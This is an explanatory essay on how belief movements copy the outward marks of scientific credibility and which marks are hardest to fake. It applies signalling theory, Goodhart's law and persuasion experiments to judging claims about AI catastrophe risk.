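# How Belief Movements Imitate the Marks of Scientific Credibility, and Which Marks Are Hardest to Fake in AI Risk Claims

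## Why outsiders judge forecasts by outward marks

People who cannot check a forecast usually judge it by its outward marks. A patient who hears that a treatment works nine times in ten notices the number, the certificate on the doctor's wall and perhaps how carefully she spoke, but he does not rerun the trial. A reader who hears that artificial intelligence (AI) has a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity's future this century has no trial to rerun, and so relies more on who said it, how many others agree, whether a model produced the figure and what the speaker stands to gain. These are credibility markers, the outward features of a claim or its source that outsiders take as signs of reliability.

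A marker is informative only because of the practice behind it, which this report calls its underlying discipline. A "70% chance of rain" is informative when it comes from a weather service that checks its percentages against how often it then rained. Imitation means showing the marker without the discipline, and people can do it with complete sincerity. Belief movements are groups that form around a shared claim and want others to accept it, so markers are useful to them whether or not they have the discipline. The term covers both abolitionists and flat-earthers, and doesn't imply that a movement's claim is true or false.

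### The novice and the two experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the question its modern form. A novice hears two people who claim expertise contradict each other. He has no opinions of his own on the subject, or none he trusts, and he will not become an expert before he has to decide. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, says he can assess either the issue or the people testifying about it. It grants that assessing the issue is extremely unpromising, because he lacks the experts' training.

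Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks this is too bleak. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman lists five sources of comparable evidence about experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

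Experts' arguments give a novice limited help in judging who is right. Most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true, and he is no better placed to judge whether they support the conclusion. He can still watch the experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes and the opponent never rebuts hers, the novice has some reason to think that she knows more and is therefore probably right. Quick, fluent replies might also suggest expertise, but debate practice and witness coaching produce them too, and Goldman treats them as far weaker evidence.

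The agreement of other experts looks stronger, and here Goldman does some mathematics. Let H be the disputed claim, X an expert who believes it and Y a second expert who agrees. X's belief is worth a certain quotient to the novice: the probability that X would believe H if H were true, divided by the probability that X would believe H if it were false. When Y agrees, the novice multiplies that quotient by another:

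P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, the top and bottom of the second quotient are both 1, so his agreement adds nothing. The same is true of a colleague who follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, if he follows as readily when X is wrong as when X is right. Suppose, for illustration, that X endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. X's endorsement then multiplies the odds on H by 4. Agreement from a thousand followers leaves that multiplier at 4, while agreement from a second expert who is equally accurate and wholly independent raises it to 16.

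So the novice needs some reason to think that Y would have caught X's mistake, perhaps because Y ran a separate experiment or checked X's reasoning for errors. Counting the people who agree does not provide that reason. Goldman says he would not advise a novice to side with scientific creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he takes creationists to depend more heavily on their opinion leaders. He assumes this dependence without measuring it, but his reasoning applies to any group for which the assumption is true.

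Credentials are an indirect form of expert agreement, because examiners confer a degree when they think the candidate has mastered the methods and accepted the facts they consider fundamental. A degree in an unsound field shows that its holder absorbed the field's errors, but to outsiders it looks the same as a degree that shows competence in a sound one. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had many credentials but much less demonstrable expertise.

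Novices can often discover experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap gives an outsider reason to discount a favourable report from a company, though it does not prove that money biased anyone's judgement, since companies may choose to study the drugs they expect to do well. A bias that runs through a whole field is harder to see. Goldman notes that researchers competing for funds may habitually overstate their findings to outsiders, in which case every colleague the novice consults shares the bias.

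Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source. A novice who cannot answer the experts' questions cannot mark their answers at the time, but may be able to do so later, because a statement that only experts can check at one time can become checkable by everyone. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. On that day anyone in the street there will know. If a forecaster keeps getting such things right, especially when thousands of wrong answers were possible, the novice can recognise the forecaster's competence without sharing it. The novice can then extend some trust to people the forecaster trains or vouches for.

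Outsiders cannot settle a forecast of human extinction by checking it against the outcome. Nobody would be left to mark a correct forecast, and a date that passes without an extinction is only weak evidence against someone who had put the chance at 10%. Outsiders can score any smaller predictions the forecaster made along the way, but for the central claim they fall back on arguments, numbers of supporters, credentials and motives. A movement can make most of these look convincing without much discipline.

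### Imitation without a deceiver

The best-known image of imitation comes from *Cargo Cult Science*, a commencement address at Caltech by the physicist Richard Feynman (1974). He described South Sea islanders who had seen aircraft land with goods during the war and wanted the planes to return. They laid out runways, lit fires along the sides and sat a man in a wooden hut, with pieces of wood on his head for headphones and bars of bamboo for antennas, but no aircraft landed. Feynman told the story as a parable about educational and psychological research, where he thought researchers were fooling themselves first of all.

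Feynman thought they generally lacked the habit of reporting everything that might make a result invalid, including rival explanations and how the experimenter had ruled them out. In 1937, as Feynman told it, a man named Young tried to train rats to enter the third door along from wherever he released them, but they kept going to the door where the food had been the time before. Young painted the doors alike, then masked the smell of the food, then covered the corridor so that the rats could not steer by the lights. They still found the door. He eventually worked out that they were recognising the sound of the floor, so he set the corridor in sand. Feynman complained that later experimenters did not use sand and never cited Young. An outsider comparing their papers with his would find a corridor, rats and results in each, and would have no reason to check whether the corridor had been set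 in sand.

Scientists in established fields also have lapses in discipline. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and the values later physicists published rose gradually instead of jumping to the right figure. According to Feynman, they looked hard for errors when their value was far above Millikan's and less hard when it was close. This discipline is a matter of degree, and a famous name can weaken it even in people who have a lot of it.

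Being systematic does not separate a science from its imitations either. In *Systematicity is necessary but not sufficient*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes (2019) challenged the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene's proposal that science is distinguished by its systematic character. She argued that homeopathy, creationism and climate change denial are all highly systematic, yet scientists reject all three. She calls them facsimile sciences because they mimic the appearance of science without meeting its standards. One of her cases is a document from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which gave its "Addendum" on climate change the same title as the US government's own report. Another is a group of scientists with real training and credentials who promoted claims that specialists in those subjects rejected. Oreskes says the motives behind facsimile science in general are "several,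 and not necessarily malicious".

Her test ultimately depends on what the relevant community of experts accepts. It gives a clear answer for homeopathy, but experts disagree about AI catastrophe. An outsider who applies the test there soon faces the same problem as Goldman's novice, who has to count the experts on each side and try to work out whose opinions depend on whose.

*Why Do Irrational Beliefs Mimic Science?* (Blancke, Boudry and Pigliucci, 2017) proposes that cultural selection explains why the imitation is so common even though nobody need intend it. *Whence pseudoscience?* (Blancke, Boudry and Braeckman, 2018) describes the mechanism at more length. People screen what they hear by asking whether it fits what they already believe and whether the source seems competent and honest. Psychologists call this faculty epistemic vigilance. It developed for conversations between two people,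 where such checks are fairly easy. Most people have only a rough idea of why science deserves its authority, so they judge technical material by its technical language, equipment and statistics. Copying these marks works because they are usually decent indicators of credibility.

When a claim circulates in several versions, listeners accept the one with a statistic and a professor attached more often than the plain one. They also prefer to repeat it, since "scientists have shown" is a useful thing to say to the next sceptic. Few of them check the evidence behind it. After enough retellings, it is the version most people have heard, although no one set out to make the claim look scientific. Blancke, Boudry and Braeckman compare this with a brightly coloured frog, which doesn't know that its skin scares off predators. They allow that some promoters are conscious frauds, but think that in perhaps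 most cases the promoters believe their own claims.

Imitating science requires a prestigious science to copy. None existed in the Middle Ages, so *What makes weird beliefs thrive?* (Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci, 2014) argues that it is a stretch to call medieval astrology a pseudoscience. The paper also argues that the discipline imitations lack comes mainly from scientific institutions. Scientists seldom refute their own favourite hypotheses, but their rivals are happy to try, and science rewards them for it. Creationists have built institutions too, but according to *From creationism to economics*, these serve to keep religious conservatives steadfast in their faith.

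The selection account is plausible, but its proponents study false beliefs, so they have little reason to stress that true claims also spread better when they cite a statistic and a professor. An outsider who sees these marks on a belief can therefore infer that it has circulated among people who respect science, but can infer little about whether it is correct.

### AI risk claims and the charge of religion

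AI risk claims are forecasts that advanced AI systems could kill or permanently disempower humanity. In the version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous in his book *Superintelligence*, a system reaches human-level ability, improves itself faster and faster until nobody can control it, and then pursues a goal that its makers specified badly. His stock example is a machine built to make paperclips that uses up the earth's resources, including people. Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky are the best-known early sources of such warnings. AI researchers and some AI company executives now make them too. Many of these people state a p(doom), slang for their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the most quoted figures, a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years, against 0.1% for climate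 change. People disagree about how much weight such figures deserve.

Some writers compare warnings about AI to religious stories of the apocalypse. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci wrote about "apocalyptic AI" in 2008. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, makes the comparison stage by stage. Apocalyptic stories begin with a corrupt world and a prophecy, pass through tribulation to a threat to humanity's survival, and end with a rescue and a paradise. In the AI version, human bodies and minds are the flawed starting point, job losses and upheaval are the tribulation, misaligned superintelligence is the mortal danger, and the researcher who solves the alignment problem (getting an AI system to share human values) is the saviour. Thelot also cites a list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, and concludes that AI warnings matter less for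 policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

Defenders of the warnings answer that resemblance to religion is no evidence of whether a claim is true. They are right as a point of logic, and Thelot's own template supports them. One of its secular examples is an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. Asteroids do hit the earth, and astronomers can calculate whether a given one will, so a template that fits asteroid defence cannot distinguish real hazards from imaginary ones. The template also fits AI less closely than it seems to. Much of the prophecy and most of the promises of paradise come from technologists who expect AI to go well. People who expect extinction mostly want to prevent the cataclysm, whereas Thelot says both stories treat it as inevitable and as necessary for what comes after.

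Part of the charge still holds, however. Two hundred failed predictions of apocalypse show that people readily announce the end of the world, and for reasons unconnected with any hazard. If people would sound the alarm about as often in a safe world as in a dangerous one, then by Goldman's quotient the alarm alone should change a listener's beliefs very little. The failed predictions cannot show that AI is safe, if only because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction to the list. The arguments and evidence keep whatever weight they had, but novices are least able to assess them.

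The same caution applies to everyone else in the dispute. AI companies and their critics also want the public to accept claims it cannot check, and they use the same markers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in 2024 that its new models performed like an "extremely smart PhD", which gives a product the standing of a credential no examiner awarded it. Thelot's case against the warnings has footnotes, a numbered scheme, a count of failed prophecies and the name of a research council. Money and reputation are at stake for safety organisations that raise funds on the danger, for firms that sell the technology, and for writers who have built a following by dismissing either.

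## How a marker loses its value as evidence

Goldman's quotient for a second expert's agreement works for any credibility marker. Take the share of disciplined claims that carry the marker and divide it by the share of undisciplined claims that carry it. Statisticians call the result a likelihood ratio, and it measures how far the marker should move someone who cannot look behind it. (How far markers do move people is a matter for experiments on readers.)

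Suppose an outsider thinks that 20% of the claims he meets on some subject are disciplined. Suppose also that 60% of disciplined claims come with a quantitative model, but only 10% of undisciplined ones do. Out of 1,000 claims, 200 are disciplined, and 120 of those have a model. Of the 800 undisciplined claims, 80 have one. So 120 of the 200 claims with a model are disciplined, and seeing a model raises the chance that a claim is disciplined from 20% to 60%. The calculation is quicker in odds, where 1 to 4 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 6 (60% divided by 10%) gives 6 to 4.

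If imitation spreads until half of the undisciplined claims also have a model, there will be 400 imitations alongside the 120 disciplined claims that have one. Those 120 are as good as before, but a claim with a model now has only a 23% chance of being disciplined, and the likelihood ratio has dropped from 6 to 1.2. A reader who hasn't noticed the change still puts the chance at 60%. If 80% of undisciplined claims acquire a model, the ratio falls below 1, and seeing a model should lower the reader's estimate to about 16%.

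### What keeps imitators out

Imitators would copy every useful marker at once if nothing stopped them. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained what might stop them. He imagined an employer who cannot tell able applicants, whose work is worth 2 to her, from less able ones, whose work is worth 1. Education teaches nothing useful in this model, but an amount y of it costs a less able applicant y, in money, time and tedium, and an able one only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

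If that amount is 1.5, a less able applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the 1 he gets without studying. An able applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she studies. The employer finds that her rule was right about everybody and keeps it. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has this effect. Below 1 the less able would study too, and above 2 nobody would.

The sorting works only if studying costs the less able sufficiently more than it costs the able. If their cost falls to the same level, the less able also net 1.25 by studying, and everyone studies. A bigger reward can have the same effect. If the educated wage rises to 3 while the threshold stays at 1.5, a less able applicant nets 1.5 by studying and so studies too. A marker that kept imitators out of an obscure subject may therefore fail once the subject attracts money and attention, even if the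 marker is no easier to produce.

Spence found that a marker can last indefinitely even when everybody shows it. Suppose that half of the applicants are able, and that the employer pays the average of 1.5 to people with 0.4 of education and 1 to people without it. Even the less able gain by studying, since they end up with 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 instead of 1. Everyone then has the diploma and the employer learns nothing from it, but an applicant without it would be paid less. Footnotes may survive in much the same way, because an author who leaves them out looks careless even to readers who know how easily anyone can add them. The applicants don't have to think of themselves as sending a signal. They only have to notice that education raises their pay, which fits the earlier point that people can imitate science sincerely.

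The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar-sounding idea about animals in 1975. Under his handicap principle, peahens can rely on a peacock's train because it is a burden that a weak bird could not survive. He held that signals must be burdensome, even wasteful, to be reliable. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue against the common conclusion that a burden is itself proof of honesty. Alan Grafen's 1990 model, which won over most biologists, requires that a bigger display harm a low-quality male more than a high-quality one, but it does not require waste. Later models showed that honest signallers may bear no burden at all, provided that cheating would harm the cheater.

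Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested this on 196 students in Budapest. A computer assigned some of them to be high-quality or low-quality senders, and every sender wanted a receiver to hand over a prize worth 1,200 forints. Receivers gained if they gave it to a high-quality sender or withheld it from a low-quality one. In the conditions where the theory predicts honesty, choosing the stronger signal over the weaker one cost low-quality senders an extra 1,500 forints, more than the prize, and cost high-quality senders an extra 200. The experimenters separately varied whether high-quality senders paid for the strong signal, sent it free or received money for sending it. The difference in cost between the two kinds of sender mattered far more to honesty than the price honest senders paid, and honesty stayed very high even when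 honest senders made a profit. The experimenters could set these costs, but an outsider has to guess at them, and should at least try to estimate how much more a marker would cost an undisciplined group than a disciplined one. A lavishly produced report is no better as evidence than a plain one if an undisciplined group with the same budget could have bought it too.

A marker can also lose its value because readers rely on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The popular version of his law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) shows that several mechanisms produce this effect. Some occur even when nobody is gaming the measure. Choosing the highest scorer on an imperfect test, for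 example, selects partly for luck, so the winner is usually less good than the score suggests. The adversarial variants require people who respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. In the standard illustration, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. Similarly, if the public believes any claim with a statistic attached, people who want to be believed have an incentive to supply statistics, sound or not.

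*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps arise between the measure and the goal. For markers, the weak form corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, where checking the marker tells a reader nothing, and the strong form to a ratio below 1, where trusting the marker leads the reader to the worse claims.

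### Generative AI and the price of careful writing

Careful writing used to be informative partly because it took effort. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products like ChatGPT, now produce it on request. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured the effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the dividing line. They had an LLM score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for evidence that the worker had read the specific job post. Near-copies of the same worker's other proposals got no credit for being tailored. They used click records to estimate how long workers spent on each proposal.

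Before ChatGPT, the average worker spent about a minute and a half on a proposal, and even that was enough to distinguish workers from one another. On jobs worth $30 to $250, a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 price cut. Employers had good reason to prefer better proposals, because among the workers they hired, each extra point on the scale went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating.

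In the last months of the data, the same improvement was worth only $15, and the score no longer predicted who would do the job well. TheYes-or-no prediction result rests on only 1,659 hired workers, but even the top of its margin of error is well below 1.7 points. Proposals from the website's own AI writing tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the higher-scoring AI-written proposals tended to take less time. The time a worker spent still predicted good work nearly as well as before, but employers could no longer judge that effort from the text.

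Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market with no written signal. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. If the model is about right, these figures show how much the proposals may have helped employers tell abler workers from less able ones.

Employers seem to have turned to workers' reputation on the website, a marker that takes longer to build. The price cut that employers valued as much as a one-standard-deviation better reputation rose from about $28 to $46. This is sensible, but it may not replace what they lost, because a marker that is hard to fake can still be a poor guide to the quality that matters. In the model of the earlier market, reputation and workers' other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

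*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models such a shift. AI saves weak applicants more effort than strong ones, so a strong applicant can no longer stand out with a slightly better letter and has to write a much better one. If the extra effort outweighs the value of being recognized, she may send the same letter as everyone else. Employers then need evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial, but their capacity to supervise is limited. Vaccari also cites a contrary result from Wiles and colleagues (2025), who found that a non-generative writing aid increased hiring with no evidence that employers were less satisfied, perhaps because clearer writing made ability easier to see.

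In science, elaborate prose has become a mild reason to doubt a paper when the reader knows that a large language model (LLM) helped write it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. They flagged probable AI help by comparing the words in each abstract with the words an LLM tends to choose, and measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. They then checked which preprints posted since the start of 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex papers were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference.

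This doesn't show that LLMs make research worse. Scientists with weaker results may use them more, and Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not identified a cause. Their detector works only from abstracts and almost certainly misses heavily edited text. Publication also depends on referees, some of whom may have marked papers down because the prose sounded like a machine. The practical worry remains despite these doubts. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors who can no longer use prose as a rough filter may fall back on an author's pedigree and institution, which would mean relying on another marker instead of assessing the work.

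Neither study looked at warnings of AI catastrophe or at attacks on them, but writers on both sides use the same kind of prose, and an LLM can supply the references, the table and the measured tone along with it. Three independent markers with a likelihood ratio of 6 each would multiply to 216 and raise a 20% estimate to about 98%. But if anyone who can get one marker also gets the other two with little extra effort, those two add nothing, and the estimate should rise only to 60%.

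### Truth, sincerity and what to ask

A worthless marker gives the reader no reason to believe or disbelieve a claim, so his estimate should stay where it was. Suppose that 80% of disciplined claims on a subject are true and 30% of undisciplined ones are. If he thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being disciplined, he should think it 40% likely to be true (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%). The marker in the earlier example would raise this to 60% if imitators had hardly used it, but to just under 42% after heavy imitation. Even if he learned that nobody had done any disciplined work behind the claim, he should still think it 30% likely to be true. On some subjects almost no undisciplined claims are true, but he has to learn that from what is known about the subject, not just from the fact that the marker has been copied.

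A marker can also be good evidence that people are sincere without being evidence that they are right. Spence made a similar point about ability, remarking in a footnote that the cost of a signal may go with one kind of ability and not with another. Suppose a man sells his house because he expects the world to end next year. He gives up little if he really thinks he will have no use for a house, while a pretender would give up a great deal, so his neighbours can conclude that he means it. But the sale is just as easy for a man who has the date wrong as for one who has it right, as long as both are equally convinced. The sale therefore has a high likelihood ratio as evidence of sincerity, but a ratio of 1 as evidence of accuracy among sincere people. The neighbours still need to know how often people with such convictions turn out to be right. Even a bet, until it is settled, shows mainly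 that the bettor is confident.

An outsider should therefore judge a marker by how hard it would be for an imitator to produce, not by how much effort honest people put into it. For example, a writer who didn't know a subject once needed weeks to write about it fluently, but can now do so quickly with an AI subscription.

A reader should ask who can verify a marker and whether anyone does. A footnote that no reader checks is no better as evidence than an invented one. Employers on Freelancer.com could see how their jobs turned out, and they began giving less weight to good proposals within months of ChatGPT's release. Readers of a forecast about the next hundred years get no such feedback, so they may keep trusting a marker long after it has lost its value as evidence.

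A marker's value as evidence also depends on how long it takes to build. Spence distinguished signals, which people can alter, from indices, which they cannot, and noted that a person's past record is unalterable when viewed from the present. A group that starts making dated predictions today needs ten years to build a ten-year record, however good its software. That record is informative only if someone has kept the failures as well as the successes.

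Finally, someone judging the claim should ask whether the marker is evidence of sincerity or accuracy. A pretender would not have sold his house, anyone can look up the sale, and the man may have spent twenty years paying for the place, but the sale shows only that he believed the date he predicted.

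## Experiments on whether scientific appearance persuades

Copying the look of science helps a belief movement only if audiences respond to it. *The illusion of credibility* (Hämmerli, Beisbart and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real posts from the social network X. The researchers took three posts that agreed with the scientific consensus, on climate change, evolution and healthcare, and paired each with a pseudoscientific post on the same topic, such as one promoting homeopathy.

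In a preparatory survey, 108 Americans saw pairs of scientific and pseudoscientific posts and picked the more appealing post in each pair. They chose the scientific post 77% of the time, so the pseudoscientific posts were at a clear disadvantage from the start. Respondents often said that graphics, statistics, named organisations and professional language made a post look scientific.

For the main experiment, the researchers edited the pseudoscientific posts to make some versions look more scientific and others less. For example, they added a statistical graph to the homeopathy post, and in one version of the climate denial post they replaced a graph with a generic picture of the weather. They also kept an unedited version of each post. The 660 participants, again Americans, saw one pair of posts on each topic, chose the more appealing post and rated how scientific each looked on a seven-point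 scale.

The more scientific features a pseudoscientific post had, the better its ratings compared with those of its scientific partner, and chance alone would very rarely produce differences that large. On climate change, the ratings of all three versions differed significantly from one another, but on healthcare only those of the most and least scientific-looking versions did.

The results for people's choices were weaker. In a test they had registered before collecting data, Hämmerli and colleagues found no significant effect of the edits on how many pseudoscientific posts each person chose, from none to three. They then sorted participants into two groups, those who had chosen the scientific post every time and those who had chosen a pseudoscientific one at least once. In this analysis, posts with added features did better than posts with features removed (p = 0.007, meaning that chance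 would produce a difference at least this large about seven times in a thousand if the edits had no effect). The effect of adding features to the original posts fell just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.054), and removing features made no detectable difference (p = 0.505).

The researchers mention the two-group split as an alternative when they describe their design, so the choice was not arbitrary. But running a second test raises the probability of getting a significant result by chance, so this one needs repeating with new participants. Hämmerli and colleagues conclude that pseudoscientific posts resembling scientific ones are "more likely to attract clicks", which is a firmer claim than their evidence supports. In addition, the "clicks" were survey answers about which post was more appealing.

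The experiment also does not show that anyone believed the posts. The researchers left out a question about credibility because, in the preparatory survey, people who found a post scientific usually found it credible too (a correlation of 0.78). But that correlation came from unedited posts, and someone can notice that a graph makes a homeopathy post look more scientific without trusting homeopathy any more.

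### Equations and charts

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics into social science and came to suspect that people there were too easily impressed by equations. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other about job prospects after prison. He ended one of the two, chosen at random, with a sentence announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and giving an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it had no bearing on either abstract.

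The nonsense raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, a small effect of about a fifth of the standard deviation. The increase was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social science and 13.9 in a mixed group that included education, though that group had only 31 people. Among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, the average change was −1.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. Experience reading research did not help, since people who had read over 100 reports showed at least as large an effect as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson thought that mathematical training probably protected people, but he had not tested this, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

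Charts once seemed to have a much larger effect. In *Blinded with science*, Tal and Wansink (2014) gave people a short description of a new drug that reduced illness. Some also saw a simple bar chart that repeated numbers from the text. In the first experiment, 28 of the 29 people who saw the chart said that the drug really worked, compared with 21 of the 31 who did not see it. In another experiment, reported in FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014), people who saw a chemical formula expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours, compared with 3.8 hours for people who read a description in words. The lead researcher, Aner Tal, drew a sweeping conclusion in the press release, Newswise's *Blinded by non-science*: "Anything that looks scientific can make information you read a lot more convincing."

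Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, expected to confirm the result but doubted the explanation. They thought the chart might have persuaded people by helping them see how well the drug worked. They ran four replications of the chart experiments, with 623 people in total, against 61 and 56 in the two originals, and added a test of understanding. In the first version, the drug cut the share of people catching a cold from 87% to 47%. Participants had to imagine 20 people who would otherwise catch a cold and estimate how many still would if they took the drug (the best answer was 11).

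None of the four experiments found that the chart made people more confident in the drug. In the first, 87% of those who saw the chart said the drug worked, compared with 90% of those who did not. In the fourth, which recruited Americans as the original experiments had, the chart made people less confident. Together, the experiments suggest that the chart slightly improved understanding and, if anything, reduced belief. The results differed from Tal and Wansink's mainly among people who saw no chart. On a nine-point scale, their average belief in the drug was 4.7 in the original second experiment and 6.5 in the first attempt to repeat it. Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain the difference. They did not repeat the formula experiment.

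By then Brian Wansink, the other researcher on the original study, was in trouble over separate work. Yeager (2018), in *JAMA Journals Retract Six Papers by Cornell Researcher*, put his total retractions at 13. The Washington Times (2018) reported that a Cornell University committee had found academic misconduct, including misreported data and problematic statistics, and that Wansink had resigned. The chart paper had not been retracted when Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018) revisited it earlier that year. Tal told the magazine that he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of his datasets and reached the same result. The four failed replications are direct evidence against this finding, while Wansink's misconduct is a reason for caution about anything with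 his name on it.

Dragicevic and Jansen also pointed out that a chart can persuade people either by looking scientific or by making the facts clearer, which is a problem for any experiment of this kind. Only the first effect would help an imitator with nothing to report. To show that appearance alone persuaded readers, an experimenter has to check what they understood as well as what they believed.

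### Brain talk and jargon

Experiments on irrelevant neuroscience have a better replication record. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original experiments, published by Weisberg and colleagues in 2008. Participants read explanations of psychological findings such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation said that this happens because people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some versions of each added that brain scans pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which explained nothing further.

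All groups preferred the good explanations. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not among 48 neuroscience experts. The experts rated good explanations lower when they included irrelevant neuroscience.

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins followed this up in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015). The extra neuroscience sentence made explanations longer, and people prefer longer explanations, but neuroscience had an additional effect. When 255 people compared a good explanation with a bad one directly, they generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain worked as well as one with technical terms.

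Väth and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, and it lowered experts' ratings of bad explanations. But the researchers found no clear sign that experts were better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones, and some experts gave high marks to explanations that merely restated the finding.

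The same researchers had also run one of the original items as a classroom exercise in Göttingen since 2008. Across 887 students, good explanations without neuroscience scored highest, contrary to the usual pattern. Results varied a lot from year to year, and this preference became clear only after about 400 students had taken part, which is more than most of the individual experiments described so far included.

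Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants. They found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild but statistically robust effect, which varied considerably between experiments. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was, or how well they thought they understood it, than when they judged whether it was convincing or gave a verdict as mock jurors. Readers' actual understanding did not improve. Irrelevant neuroscience therefore seems better at making people feel that something has been explained than at changing their minds.

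Adding a brain image to a text has little or no influence on how credible people find it, according to *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013). The paper combined the results of ten new experiments, with nearly 2,000 people, with data from a 2008 study that had reported that a brain image made the accompanying text more credible.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether jargon raises or lowers people's opinion of an explanation. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants to find out when and why it helps. They found that jargon could make an explanation both harder to follow and more satisfying. Readers who noticed a gap in an explanation assumed that the technical term filled it. This is often reasonable, because experts do use technical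 terms as shorthand for things they could spell out. An imitator can exploit the assumption by using a technical term without having any explanation that it stands for.

Cruz and Lombrozo also found a partial remedy. When people tried to explain something themselves, they became less generous to poor explanations full of jargon and better at judging how much they could explain. Readers without expertise can try this by restating a technical claim in their own words and checking whether their version still gives a reason for it.

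### From a first impression to a lasting belief

Most of these experiments recorded a judgement within minutes. Participants in the chart replications typically finished in about two minutes, and Väth and colleagues' survey took around ten. Neither team checked later whether the impression had lasted, and nor did Eriksson or Hämmerli and colleagues. Someone who joins a belief movement may spend years reading its material, meeting its members and hearing objections to it, and a two-minute test cannot show how much graphs contributed to that person's belief.

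Participants also had little reason to care whether the claims were true. Dragicevic and Jansen asked some people in the fourth experiment why they had rated the drug highly despite doubting that a company could make one like it. Eight people from the group without a chart replied. Six said the numbers suggested the drug worked, and two pointed out that the trial was fictional or theoretical. Some people were apparently accepting the numbers for the sake of the exercise. They might be harder to convince about a drug they had to pay for, or a danger that would require them to change their plans.

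The effect of a chart also depends on people's existing opinions. Dragicevic and Jansen cite experiments by Pandey and colleagues, using real data on social issues, in which charts were more persuasive than tables for people who were neutral or already favourable, while tables worked better on people who were opposed. Similarly, in the fourth chart experiment, the chart did relatively worse among people who doubted that such a drug was possible. A movement's graphs may therefore reassure its supporters more than they convert its opponents.

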